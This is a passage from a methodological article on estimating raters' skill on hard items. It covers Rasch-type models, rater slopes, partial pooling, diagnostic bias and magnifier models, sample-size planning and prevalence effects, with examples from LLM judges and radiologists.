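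This correction may be too small. The panel included four Qwen models and three each from the Gemma, Phi, Llama and Ministral families, so most random splits put models from the same family in both halves. The mistakes these models share raise the correlation between the halves, and the hardest fifth of items might be less hard for a rater from outside these families. OpenChat-3.5 was the only model of its family on the panel, which may have helped it in the hardest bin.

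In the hardest bin, all five models did worse than the 20% accuracy expected from picking one of the five labels at random. Selecting the answers with the most mistakes can cause this. Even if all 17 models had guessed at random, accuracy on the fifth of answers with the most mistakes would be about 8%. The models also made systematic errors. As difficulty rose, they increasingly labelled other kinds of answer "partially correct", and they often labelled partially correct answers "correct". Some of the experts' labels may be wrong as well. The gap between 16.6% and 2.1% shows that the models differ on answers that most of them mislabel, but it isn't good evidence that any of them can judge such answers.

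The ability estimates were much more stable than the difficulty estimates. When the researchers split the answers, rather than the models, into halves, the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.996 on SciEntsBank and 0.994 on Beetle. This is usual with few raters and many items, and it makes the overall ranking of the models more trustworthy than the list of the hardest answers.

Cong and colleagues also found that models whose accuracy fell steeply on one dataset tended to show a steep fall on the other, with a correlation of 0.84. They take this as a sign that sensitivity to difficulty is a fairly stable trait. They may be right, but the correlation could partly reflect overall ability, because the accuracy of a model that is seldom right cannot fall far.

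### Experts' ratings and trainees' own impressions

Asking experts which items are difficult avoids using the tested raters' errors. In *Radiology Trainee Performance in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, Grimm, Zhang and colleagues (2016) compared experts' difficulty ratings with trainees'. Digital breast tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that produces a three-dimensional image. Three expert breast radiologists and 27 trainees with no experience of the technique interpreted the same 60 cases and rated the difficulty of each. The experts' consensus provided the reference labels. The AUC in the table is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing.

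| | Positive cases flagged | Negative cases cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rated the case easy | 78% | 77% | 0.816 |
| Experts rated the case hard | 61% | 65% | 0.645 |
| Trainee rated the case easy | 54% | 81% | 0.704 |
| Trainee rated the case hard | 78% | 56% | 0.696 |

The trainees did much worse on the cases that experts considered hard. Their AUC was almost the same for cases they themselves rated hard and cases they rated easy, but the kind of mistake they made differed greatly. They flagged more of both the positive and the negative cases when they found them hard. In signal detection terms, their cut-off moved while their sensitivity stayed about the same.

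Mazurowski (2013), in *Difficulty of mammographic cases in the context of resident training*, had reported a similar pattern in a preliminary experiment. Cases that trainees rated as difficult had more false alarms, while cases that an expert rated as difficult had more missed abnormalities. Health Imaging's *Mammography interpretation difficulty affects more than number of errors* reports Grimm and colleagues' explanation for the results of another of their studies, that a trainee who does not notice a subtle mass has no reason to think the case difficult. A rater's own sense of difficulty will therefore miss some of the most important hard items, those the rater gets wrong without suspecting it. The three studies agree, but they come from overlapping groups of researchers, so they are not entirely independent.

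An AI rater's confidence can be more informative. In the Google DeepMind study of chatbot sentences, the AI rater's accuracy dropped sharply on the sentences it was least confident about, and much more than people's did. Because the researchers chose those sentences by the AI rater's confidence, the larger drop doesn't show that AI raters are worse than people at judging hard items in general. If the researchers had chosen the sentences people were least sure about, people's accuracy might have dropped more than the AI rater's.

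Experts' difficulty ratings also cause a problem when the same experts supply the reference labels, as they did for Grimm and colleagues. Experts are more likely to be wrong on the cases they find difficult, and a trainee who correctly disagreed with them would have been marked wrong. Part of the drop from 0.816 to 0.645 could therefore come from errors in the labels.

### Items that are hard for people and items that are hard for AI models

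Expert ratings may also be a poor guide to what is hard for an AI rater. Kordi and colleagues compared difficulty estimates derived entirely from language models with school grade levels, experts' ratings and other measures based on people's idea of difficulty. Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. However, the study measured how hard questions were to answer, rather than how hard work was to judge.

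*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* makes the comparison for judging. Eight people, three of them experts, had marked 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The 17 models that graded the short answers also marked the summaries. The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model separately to each group's marks. They measured *residual hardness*, the average distance between the marks that raters gave a summary on one criterion and the marks the Rasch model predicted. If the Rasch model predicts marks of 3.4 and 2.6 from two raters who give 5 and 2, the distances are 1.6 and 0.6, and the residual hardness is 1.1.

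The two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality had a correlation of 0.37, but the correlation for residual hardness, comparing each summary on each criterion, was only 0.15. The contrast was sharper when the comparison was limited to the three experts and the seven largest models, with rank correlations of 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for residual hardness. An AI rater can therefore agree fairly well with experts about which summaries are good and still deviate from its predicted marks on quite different summaries than the experts do.

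Some of this contrast is probably noise. The human figure for a summary on one criterion is based on at most eight marks, and two noisy measures will have a low correlation even if the underlying difficulty is the same. Averaging over the four criteria removes some of the noise and raises the correlation from 0.15 to 0.28. The differences between criteria are better established because each is based on all 1,600 summaries. If "hard" means above the group's own median, checking a summary's consistency with its source was hard in 75% of cases for the AI raters and 51% for people, while judging coherence was hard in 35% of cases for the AI raters and 57% for people.

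Residual hardness is also closer to a measure of disagreement than of error. Among the human raters, its rank correlations with a measure of agreement that gives credit for near misses were between −0.83 and −0.87. Difficulty labels based on residual hardness, or on how much experts disagree, therefore miss mistakes that raters share and pick up items that are ambiguous or may have the wrong reference label.

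These differences matter when an organisation chooses between a person and an AI system as a rater. If a panel of people defines the hard items, many of them will be hard mainly for people, which will give the AI system an advantage. A set defined by an AI panel would favour the person. Testing both candidates on both sets would show how much the result depends on the choice of panel.

### Predicting difficulty from the item itself

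An item's features, such as its length, can be measured before anyone judges it, so they don't depend on any rater's luck. But simple features predict difficulty poorly. In the short-answer study, the best predictor was how strongly the reference answer implied the student's answer, as measured by another language model. Its correlation with difficulty was about −0.3 on both datasets, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The length of the student's answer had almost no relation to difficulty.

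A feature that predicts difficulty for one kind of item may not predict it for another. Kordi and colleagues found that questions with longer answers tended to be harder in a mathematics dataset (correlation 0.56) but easier in a multi-subject dataset (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another.

The summarization researchers tried to predict which marks would be easy for people but hard for AI raters, using the words in the article and summary, their lengths, and counts of digits and negations. Given one such mark and one other, their model ranked the correct one higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did even worse on articles outside its training data. These predictions are too weak to determine which items count as hard in a test, but they might help an organisation choose which incoming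 items to send to a second rater.

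## How can hard-item skill be estimated separately from skill on easy items?

Once a separate panel has picked out the hard items, an organisation can estimate a rater's skill on them by counting correct verdicts. Rater A is right on 50 of the 100 hard items and Rater B on 75. The 95% interval is about 40% to 60% for A and about 66% to 82% for B. If the two raters' mistakes are unrelated, B's 25-point lead has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

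This direct estimate needs no statistical model, and a rater can't raise it by doing well on easy items. But it treats all the hard items alike and uses only 100 of the 1,000 verdicts. Statistical models can use more of the data, though some of their assumptions allow skill on easy items to affect the estimate.

### Correcting for guesses

The direct estimate still includes lucky guesses. If a rater guesses evenly between two verdicts on the items they don't know, as in the guessing model behind kappa, the share of items they know is twice their accuracy, minus one. Under this assumption, A knows 98% of the easy items and none of the hard ones, and B knows 92% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones.

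The correction doubles the width of the intervals. B's share of known hard items could be anything from 31% to 65%, and A's from −19% to 19%. The true share can't be negative, but recording negative estimates as zero would bias the average upward. If an organisation did that for many raters who were purely guessing on 100 items, the raters would appear to know 4% of the items on average, because unlucky scores would no longer fully offset lucky ones.

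The formula also assumes that a rater who doesn't know the answer is right half the time. Rater A might know 30 of the 100 hard items and get only 20 of the other 70 right because their wording points to the wrong answer, which would still give a total of 50. The corrected figure is therefore better read as skill beyond guessing than as a count of known items.

*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) uses a three-parameter model that gives each item its own guessing floor, the minimum chance that a rater will get it right. Each rater has two abilities, one for items whose true category is positive and one for negative items. A rater who leans towards "accurate" will have a higher ability on accurate sentences than on inaccurate ones. If every item has the same difficulty and discrimination and nobody guesses, only the raters' abilities remain, and the model reduces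 to one Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

Han and colleagues designed the model to work without reference labels, so it can fit the same verdicts almost equally well by reversing every item's category and treating the raters as usually wrong. To exclude this solution, they require each rater's accuracies on positive and negative items, before any adjustment for the items, to add up to more than 100%.

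Even this model can't describe A and B. Within each category, a rater with higher ability has a higher chance of a correct verdict on every item, so one rater can't be better than another on the easy items and worse on the hard ones. Describing A and B requires a model in which difficulty affects some raters more than others.

### A slope for each rater

The Rasch model rates A and B almost equally because it uses only their total scores. One way to extend it is to give each rater a slope, s, for the effect of difficulty:

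ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − s × b

A rater with a slope of 2 loses two logits for every extra logit of difficulty, b. If everyone's slope is 1, this is the Rasch model again. With the difficulties from the earlier example, zero for the easy items and three for the hard ones, the fit is:

| | θ | Slope | Accuracy at difficulty 0 | Accuracy at difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4.60 | 1.53 | 99% | 50% |
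| Rater B | 3.18 | 0.69 | 96% | 75% |

The two raters should be equally good at a difficulty of about 1.7, where each is right 88% of the time. An organisation could use this to send easier items to A and harder ones to B. But the fit uses only two levels of difficulty, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Having both raters judge a group of items of medium difficulty would show whether B really becomes more accurate than A near 1.7.

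The data alone don't determine this model's scale. If each θ is adjusted to match, the predictions stay the same when every difficulty is doubled and every slope halved, or when every difficulty is shifted by the same amount. Researchers therefore have to fix both the zero and the unit, for example by taking the difficulties from a separate panel whose average slope they set to 1. The rater must also have judged items of at least two different difficulties.

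The choice of zero determines who has the higher θ. A leads because zero lies at the easy items, and B would lead by 1.1 logits if it lay at the hard ones. The way one writes the equation matters too. Mignemi and colleagues apply the slope to the whole difference between the work's quality and the threshold for a mark. They also split the logarithm of that slope into one part for the rater and one for the criterion, so a criterion that separates good work from bad poorly doesn't count against the rater. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the corresponding equation is:

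ln(P / (1 − P)) = s × (θ − b)

θ is now the difficulty at which a rater is right half the time, which is 3.0 for A and 4.6 for B. The fit is identical, but B now has the higher "ability". Reporting each rater's predicted accuracy at several difficulties is safer than ranking raters by θ.

A straight line also doesn't account for guessing. At a difficulty of 4, it predicts that A will be right only 18% of the time, although tossing a coin would give 50%. Adding a guessing floor of one half fixes this, but then A has no finite slope estimate. A's accuracy on the hard items is exactly 50%, so A appears to know none of them, and a steeper slope always fits slightly better. Even if A's accuracy were about 60%, the upper end of its interval, the slope would be at least 1.8, compared with an estimate of 0.8 for B. A Bayesian prior would give A a finite slope, but its value would depend heavily on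 the prior.

### Two correlated abilities

A second approach gives each rater one ability for easy items, θ_E, and another for hard items, θ_H:

easy items: ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_E − b

hard items: ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_H − b

The model treats each rater's pair of abilities as a draw from a population in which the two have a correlation, ρ. If ρ is 1 and both abilities vary equally between raters, this is effectively the Rasch model. If ρ is zero, skill on easy items is no guide to skill on hard ones. With the difficulty in each group set to zero, and without using any information about other raters, the estimates in logits are:

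| | Easy-item ability (standard error) | Hard-item ability (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4.60 (0.34) | 0.00 (0.20) |
| Rater B | 3.18 (0.17) | 1.10 (0.23) |

A's ability on easy items has the largest standard error, although it comes from 900 verdicts, because A made only nine mistakes on them.

Researchers have to decide in advance which items belong to which group. Each column also has its own zero, so readers can compare A with B within a column, but the 4.60 and the 0.00 are on different scales unless other data link them.

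The correlation between raters' abilities on easy and hard items is much harder to estimate than the abilities themselves. Two raters aren't enough to estimate it, since any two points lie on a straight line. If 12 raters show a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.94, before allowing for error in the ability estimates.

### Interactions between raters and groups of items

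A third approach keeps one overall ability but adds a term, u, for how much better or worse the rater does on a group of items than that ability suggests:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + u

For A, u is +0.63 on the easy items and −0.63 on the hard ones, and for B the signs are reversed. The terms must add up to zero for each rater and within each group. Otherwise one could raise a rater's θ and lower both of that rater's terms by the same amount without changing the fit.

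This version makes it easy to test whether the raters' profiles really differ. Rater A loses 4.6 logits between the easy and the hard items, and rater B loses 2.1. The difference of 2.5 logits has a standard error of about 0.5, so it is far too large to be due to chance.

Interaction terms also work with more than two groups. For example, each of the four essay topics in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater’s Capability in Educational Assessment* could have its own term. Topic terms can matter in a study of hard items because, if most of the hard items are about sport, a rater who knows little about sport will seem poor at hard items in general. Including terms for both topic and difficulty can separate poor knowledge of a topic from poor skill on hard items, but only if each topic has both easy and hard items.

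Some interaction terms do not reveal a weakness on hard items. Mignemi and colleagues let a rater's severity vary from one person's work to the next, and they assume that these deviations are independent of one another and average zero. The size of the variation shows how uneven a rater is, but the model has no term for a rater who is consistently too harsh or too lenient on hard cases.

When there are only two groups of items and each rater's estimates use only that rater's results, all three approaches have two free parameters per rater, so they reproduce A's and B's accuracies exactly and add nothing to the direct count. They become useful when difficulty has many levels, when raters have judged different items, or when the organisation wants to use other raters' results to improve an estimate.

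### Partial pooling

When a rater has judged only a few hard items, a direct estimate of their skill on hard items is imprecise. *Partial pooling* combines that estimate with a prediction based on the rater's performance on easy items and on how earlier raters did on both kinds.

Imagine that many earlier raters averaged 96% on easy items, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 60% on hard items, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between the two was 0.8. A's 99% on the easy items is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the predicted accuracy on hard items is 60 + 0.8 × 1.5 × 10, or 72%. Raters typically differ from such predictions by 10 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 6 points. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

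pooled estimate = w × observed accuracy + (1 − w) × predicted accuracy

w = v / (v + e²)

Here v is the squared spread around the prediction (36), and e is the standard error of the observed accuracy. If A judged only 20 hard items and got 10 right, e is 11.2 points and w, the weight on the observed 50%, is 0.22. The pooled estimate is then 67%.

| | Observed on hard items | Predicted from easy items | Pooled, 20 hard items | Pooled, 100 hard items |
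|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 50% | 72% | 67% | 59% |
| Rater B | 75% | 60% | 64% | 70% |

Pooling reduces the calculated standard error of A's estimate from 11.2 points to 5.3, which would take 89 hard items to achieve by counting alone. But the pooled estimate is 17 points above A's true accuracy on hard items, which is 50%. It also wrongly ranks A ahead of B, as raw agreement does, because both methods treat A's excellent record on easy items as evidence about the hard ones.

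The correlation largely determines how far the model adjusts each rater's estimate. If it were zero, the model would pull both raters towards the average of 60%, and with 20 hard items the estimates would be 56% for A and 68% for B. A's estimate would be 60% at a correlation of 0.42 and 72% at 0.94, the two ends of the interval for 12 raters. An organisation that has tested 12 raters therefore can't tell from its data whether A is average on hard items or far above average.

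Pooling is reasonable here if the new candidate resembles the earlier raters. In the imagined population, only about one rater in 8,000 with A's record on easy items would be as poor on the hard ones. When a rater with that record gets 10 out of 20 on the hard items, bad luck is therefore a likelier explanation than poor skill, and an organisation that used the pooled estimates for many candidates would make smaller errors on average. But if the earlier raters were people and A is an AI system, the correlation among people may be no guide to A.

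The choice of method also depends on what the estimate is for. *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception* describes a study in which participants looked at mammograms, first briefly and then for longer, and rated how confident they were that something was abnormal. Conventional methods typically need many trials per condition, such as 60, to fit an ROC curve, so the researchers used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which pools data across people and pulls each person's estimates towards those of the group. Pooling suits research on how people in general perceive images. It is less suited to an organisation choosing between A and B, which wants to know how they differ from other raters, because pooling reduces those differences in the estimates.

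A panel of five raters is also too small to model as a population, though Mignemi and colleagues consider population models feasible in areas like odour perception, where studies have many raters. With a small panel, it seems better to report the direct estimate with its wide interval, and to show any pooled estimate beside it with the correlation it relies on.

### Diagnostic bias and the diagnostic magnifier

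In medicine, a case is often hard because the patient is close to the line between healthy and ill. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Rater Diagnostic Skills in Binary Classification Processes*, built a model of yes-or-no diagnoses around this idea and illustrated it with a mammography example. Each patient has a hidden severity, which the model links to whether the patient turned out to have the disease. Each radiologist has a *diagnostic bias*, a general lean towards or against reporting disease, and a *diagnostic magnifier*, which governs how strongly the patient's severity affects the report. A simple model of this type is:

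probability of reporting disease = Φ(bias + magnifier × severity)

The function Φ turns a number into a probability using the standard bell curve. It gives 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 99.9% for 3. A patient is hardest to classify when the sum in the brackets is close to zero, because the radiologist is about equally likely to report either verdict. When the magnifier is large, fewer patients have sums close to zero.

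Two hypothetical groups of cases, one clear and one borderline, can show how the two parameters affect accuracy. Half the patients in each group have cancer. In the clear cases, severity is 3 for patients with cancer and −3 for healthy ones. In the borderline cases, it is 0.5 and −0.5.

| | Clear cases correct | Borderline cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Magnifier 2, no bias | over 99.9% | 84% |
| Magnifier 2, bias of 2 towards reporting cancer | over 99.9% | 58% |
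| Magnifier 0.5, no bias | 93% | 60% |

The last two radiologists are about equally accurate on the borderline cases, but for different reasons. The biased one reports cancer in nearly all the borderline patients who have it and also in 84% of those who don't. This radiologist could reach 84% accuracy by demanding stronger evidence before reporting cancer. The one with the small magnifier has no bias to correct and would need to get better at reading the images. Counting correct verdicts on hard items would not distinguish the two radiologists unless missed cancers and false alarms were counted separately.

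The magnifier, not the bias, fixes a radiologist's ROC curve. Changing the bias raises or lowers detections and false alarms together, which moves the radiologist along the same curve. Lin and colleagues show that a radiologist with a larger magnifier has a better curve at every point. For example, let severity follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for patients with cancer and on −1 for healthy patients. The radiologist's sensitivity, in the signal-detection sense, is then:

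sensitivity = 2 × magnifier / √(1 + magnifier²)

The formula for the area under the curve does not include bias. A radiologist with a magnifier of 0.5 has an area of 0.74, and one with a magnifier of 2 has an area of 0.90. If both accept false alarms on 10% of healthy patients, the first detects 35% of cancers and the second 69%. Even an unlimited magnifier would give an area of only 0.92, because some healthy patients look more severe than some who have cancer.

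Lin and colleagues also weigh how serious each kind of mistake is, to identify strong and poor raters and suggest how each rater should change. Bias is presumably easier to change than skill, since the rater only needs to use a different cut-off.

*Measuring rater bias in diagnostic tests with ordinal ratings* (2021) extends the approach to ratings with several ordered categories and applies it to breast imaging and uterine cancer. It describes the magnifier as robust to prevalence, unlike the usual accuracy figures for diseased and healthy patients. This is plausible because the magnifier describes how a radiologist responds to a given severity, however many patients have it. But doubling every severity and halving every magnifier would leave the fit unchanged. Magnifiers from two hospitals are therefore comparable only if shared patients or some other link puts severity on the same scale.

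Economists have addressed a similar problem by separating skill from preferences. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied radiologists whose rates of diagnosing pneumonia vary widely. Standard methods attribute such variation to preferences, such as how much a doctor fears missing a case. Chan and colleagues also allow for differences in skill, and show that one can estimate both if patients are assigned to radiologists close to randomly. If radiologists differed only in preferences, those who diagnose more pneumonia would miss fewer cases, so if they miss more, radiologists must also differ in skill. The descriptive evidence suggested that skill accounted for much of the variation in diagnosis rates.

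The magnifier model doesn't fit A and B. Neither leans towards one verdict, so both have a bias of zero, and without bias the rater with the larger magnifier must be better on both clear and borderline cases. With severities chosen to match B's accuracy on both kinds of item and A's 99% on the easy ones, the model predicts that A is right on 81% of the hard items.

### Testing a model on the hard items

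Each of these models can give a precise but wrong estimate of hard-item skill, so each should be tested on hard items. The most direct test is to fit the model without some of these items and then predict the results on them. In the pooling example, the model was fitted to 20 hard items and would predict that A gets 54 of the other 80 right, give or take about 6. A would actually get about 40. For B, the prediction would be 51 and the result about 60. Errors of this size in opposite directions would suggest that the model gives too much weight to the easy items.

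Another test, the *posterior predictive check*, simulates many new sets of verdicts from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. Han and colleagues compare the simulated and actual vote counts for each item and each rater. They apply the check to X-rays that five dentists examined for early tooth decay, and to sentence pairs where online workers judged whether one sentence implied the other.

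Checking each rater's total number of correct answers is a sensible general test of the model, but it would not expose a poor estimate of hard-item skill. The Rasch model predicts A's total of 941 almost perfectly because A's ability estimate is set to match that total. Counting the hard items separately reveals the problem. In simulations from the Rasch model, A would get about 65 hard items right on average, and would get 50 (the actual number) or fewer right less than 1% of the time. B would get 75 (the actual number) or more right about 4% of the time.

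Averages over all items can also hide difficulty with particular items in real data. *Assessing Agreement between Multiple Raters with Missing Rating Information* fitted a model to the grades, from 1 to 3, that raters gave breast tumours. The simulated share of ratings in each grade was very close to the observed share. But for about 15 samples, there was no clear consensus, and most raters had a fairly low probability of matching the most common grade. Consensus was also weaker on samples where the most common grade was 2, which has a neighbouring grade on either side. A check on these samples alone would be more informative about hard-item skill than a check on all the tumours.

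The organisation should also check whether the extra parameters improve on the plain Rasch model. For A and B, giving each rater a separate slope raises the logarithm of the probability of the verdicts by about 16. If the Rasch model were correct, twice this increase would exceed 6 only about 5% of the time. Here it is 32, so the separate slopes are clearly justified. But a model with more parameters always fits the existing data at least as well, and with fewer hard items the improvement could easily be noise. *Leave-one-out cross-validation*, which Han and colleagues use, guards against this by predicting each verdict from all the others. Adding up its results separately for the hard items shows whether the extra parameters improve predictions on those items.

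Models with one number per rater and one per item are still common in research on accuracy. *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* uses one to compare how well people read medical images on three types of monitor. One type multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about four compared with the reference type, which raised estimated accuracy from 94% to 98%. The model applies the same multiplier to every image, so it implies that an image readers get right half the time on the reference monitor would reach 80% on the better one. If that is true, the better monitor helps much more with hard images than it does on average. The researchers could test this by letting the monitor's effect vary with image difficulty.

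## How many hard items are needed, and how should they be chosen?

Even a good model can't make up for a sample with too few hard items. Suppose an organisation audits 200 random items with the same mix as the original 1,000. About 20 will be hard, though luck could easily make it 15 or 25. Rater A is right on half of such items and Rater B on three quarters. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the 25-point gap between them is:

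√(0.50 × 0.50 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 0.148

The standard error is about 15 points, so a 95% interval around the expected gap would run from −4 to 54 points. A would do at least as well as B in about 6% of such audits. With 100 hard items, the standard error falls to 6.6 points, and A would almost never do as well as B.

### Working out the sample size

To estimate a rater's accuracy on hard items, p, to within a margin of m with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about this many hard items:

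n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

| Accuracy on hard items | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 75% | 72 | 288 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. If only a tenth of the items in a random sample are hard, measuring B's accuracy on them to within 5 points would take about 2,880 reference labels. The organisation has to guess p in advance, and 50% is the cautious guess because it gives the largest n.

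The smaller the difference in accuracy between two raters, the more hard items they must judge to detect it. If their accuracies are 50% and 75%, each rater must judge about 55 hard items to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. If their accuracies are 65% and 75%, each must judge about 330.

The formula fails for a rater who makes no mistakes, because the margin would be zero. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how much time AI assistance saves, gives a standard rule for this case. About 3/q checks without an error are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below q. A perfect score on 30 hard items is therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

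All these figures assume that the test items are a random sample of the hard items the rater will face, and that a mistake on one item doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. Sentences from the same chatbot answer can violate the second assumption. If the hard items come in groups of five, and the correctness of verdicts within a group has a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. B would then need about 130 hard items instead of 72. Asking an AI rater for several verdicts on the same item does not increase n.

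### When both raters judge the same items

If A and B judge the same hard items, the precision of the comparison depends on how far their mistakes overlap. Let *b* be the share of items that only B gets right and *c* the share that only A gets right. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is:

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If A's and B's mistakes are unrelated, b is 0.375 and c is 0.125, and with 100 items the standard error is 6.6 points, as before. If A also misjudges every item that B misjudges, c is zero and the standard error falls to 4.3 points. If A and B never misjudge the same item, it rises to 8.3 points.

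Having both raters judge the same items usually makes a comparison more precise, because some items are harder for everyone and so most raters' mistakes overlap somewhat. It won't improve precision much here if A is purely guessing on the hard items, since A's mistakes would then be unrelated to B's. Using the same items is still safer, because neither rater can get an easier batch.

### Oversampling hard items and weighting back

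An organisation that can sort its items in advance, for example with a separate panel, can sample 100 easy and 100 hard items instead of accepting 20 hard items in every 200. B would have much higher raw agreement than A on this sample, as on the earlier sample in which half the items were hard. To estimate accuracy in ordinary work, the organisation multiplies each rater's accuracy on the easy items by 0.9 and on the hard items by 0.1, then adds the two. This gives the original 94.1% for A and 93.9% for B.

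The larger number of hard items makes the estimates of hard-item skill more than twice as precise, at little or no cost to the overall estimate:

| Standard error with 200 items, in points | 20 hard, 180 easy | 100 hard, 100 easy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A, hard items | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| Rater B, hard items | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Rater A, overall | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Rater B, overall | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Some oversampling of hard items is worthwhile even if only overall accuracy matters, because verdicts on hard items vary more. The overall estimate is most precise when hard items make up 36% of the sample for A and 20% for B.

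The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If the panel misses a third of the hard items, those items end up in the "easy" group, but the weighted total will still be right on average as long as the organisation samples randomly within each group and knows each group's share of the work. It should therefore sample from every group. An error in the shares matters more, since B overtakes A once hard items make up more than about 10.7% of the work.

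### Anchor items and connected designs

Organisations often can't give every rater the same items. They may test candidate raters in different years and need new items because the old ones have become known. *Anchor items*, which appear in every version of a test, make the versions comparable. Suppose last year's ten raters averaged 65% on their hard items and this year's ten averaged 75% on a new set. If both groups averaged 60% on the 30 anchors, this year's raters are probably no better, and the new items are easier.

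Anchors should resemble the other items in topic and difficulty, and they must stay secret. If this year's raters had already seen the anchors, or an AI rater had been trained on them, the raters would look better than they are. The organisation can check for this by looking for anchors that have become much easier than the rest since last year.

When each item gets only a few verdicts, it also matters which raters judge which items. Suppose six raters judge 300 items, with two verdicts per item, so that each rater judges 100. If raters 1 and 2 share one batch, 3 and 4 another, and 5 and 6 a third, the pairs have no items in common, so the organisation can't compare raters from different pairs unless it assigned the items at random.

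Arranging the raters in a ring, so that each shares 50 items with each neighbour, connects everyone with the same number of verdicts, but raters on opposite sides can be compared only through two others. If each of the 15 possible pairs shares 20 items instead, every pair can be compared directly. In a simple model with one number per rater and one per item, the standard error of the difference between opposite raters is about a third larger in the ring than in the all-pairs design.

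### Choosing items as the test goes on

In *adaptive testing*, a computer uses the rater's verdicts so far to choose the next item, picking the one expected to provide the most information about ability. With two possible verdicts and a guessing floor of one half, estimating ability with a standard error of 0.3 logits takes about 120 ideally chosen items. It takes about 500 if they are all three logits too easy, and about 1,000 if they are all two logits too hard. The hardest available items are therefore a poor choice for most raters, and a test for several raters should cover a range of difficulty.

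Adaptive testing can also change which rater ranks first. With the difficulties assumed earlier, zero for the easy items and three for the hard ones, the Rasch model put A slightly ahead of B on the full 1,000 items. An adaptive test based on the same model would soon give both raters mostly hard items, because they get nearly all the easy ones right. A's estimated ability would settle near 3.0 logits and B's near 4.1. The ranking depends on the choice of items because the Rasch model doesn't fit these raters. If it did, the choice would affect only the precision of the estimates.

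An adaptive test also needs good difficulty estimates in advance, which small panels can't provide. Because each rater gets different items, a rater's share of correct verdicts means little. A random set of hard items is better for estimating how often a rater will be right.

### Raters who expect more positive cases

The sample-size formula applies separately to each kind of mistake. To measure how often a rater misses hard inaccurate sentences, the organisation needs at least 72 such sentences, not just 72 hard items of any kind. If inaccurate sentences are rare, the organisation will probably add extra ones to the test. Raters who notice may then change their cut-off for flagging a sentence.

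The balanced rater in the signal-detection example missed 16% of the inaccurate sentences and wrongly flagged 16% of the accurate ones when half the sentences were inaccurate. If only 10% of the sentences at work are inaccurate and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, this rater's best cut-off is 1.1 standard deviations higher. With that cut-off, the rater misses 54% of the inaccurate sentences but wrongly flags only 2% of the accurate ones, and overall accuracy rises from 84% to 93%. A miss rate predicted from the balanced test would therefore be far too low, although the rater's skill is the same in both settings.

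Experiments have often found such a *prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when a target was present 50% of the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the effect in working radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later judged all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20%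 to 27%, which could be chance. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier, so those seven were visible. But the two conditions differed in setting as well as prevalence, and the radiologists knew that the second was a study.

Feedback seems to cause at least part of the prevalence effect. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, showed 803 people online photographs of skin lesions in blocks of 80, with either 20% or 50% melanomas. When participants were told after each verdict whether they were right, they were more reluctant to report melanoma in the low-prevalence blocks, and this reluctance carried over to the next block. Without feedback, prevalence made no significant difference.

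Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, used this effect deliberately. They asked 290 people on DiagnosUs, a commercial labelling app, to look for cancerous white blood cells. Participants received feedback on a third of the images, for which the answers were known. The rest were ordinary work, in which 20% of the cells were cancerous. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, participants typically missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary work and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. When 50% of the feedback images were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose, although the ordinary work had not changed. Some of the researchers work for the company that runs the app, but the result fits Wolfe's. Test items that come with feedback can therefore change the judgements they are meant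 to measure.

The evidence from radiologists is less consistent. *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed an experiment in which 14 radiologists looked for three chest abnormalities at five levels of prevalence. Prevalence had not measurably changed the area under the ROC curve, but the radiologists were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer, the opposite of the usual effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarer lesions were no more likely to be missed, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

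Telling radiologists what to expect has also had mixed results. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, radiologists who expected more abnormal images spent longer on each one, but their accuracy did not measurably change. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) reports that 33 radiologists over-reported abnormalities on chest X-rays when patients' clinical histories led them to expect more.

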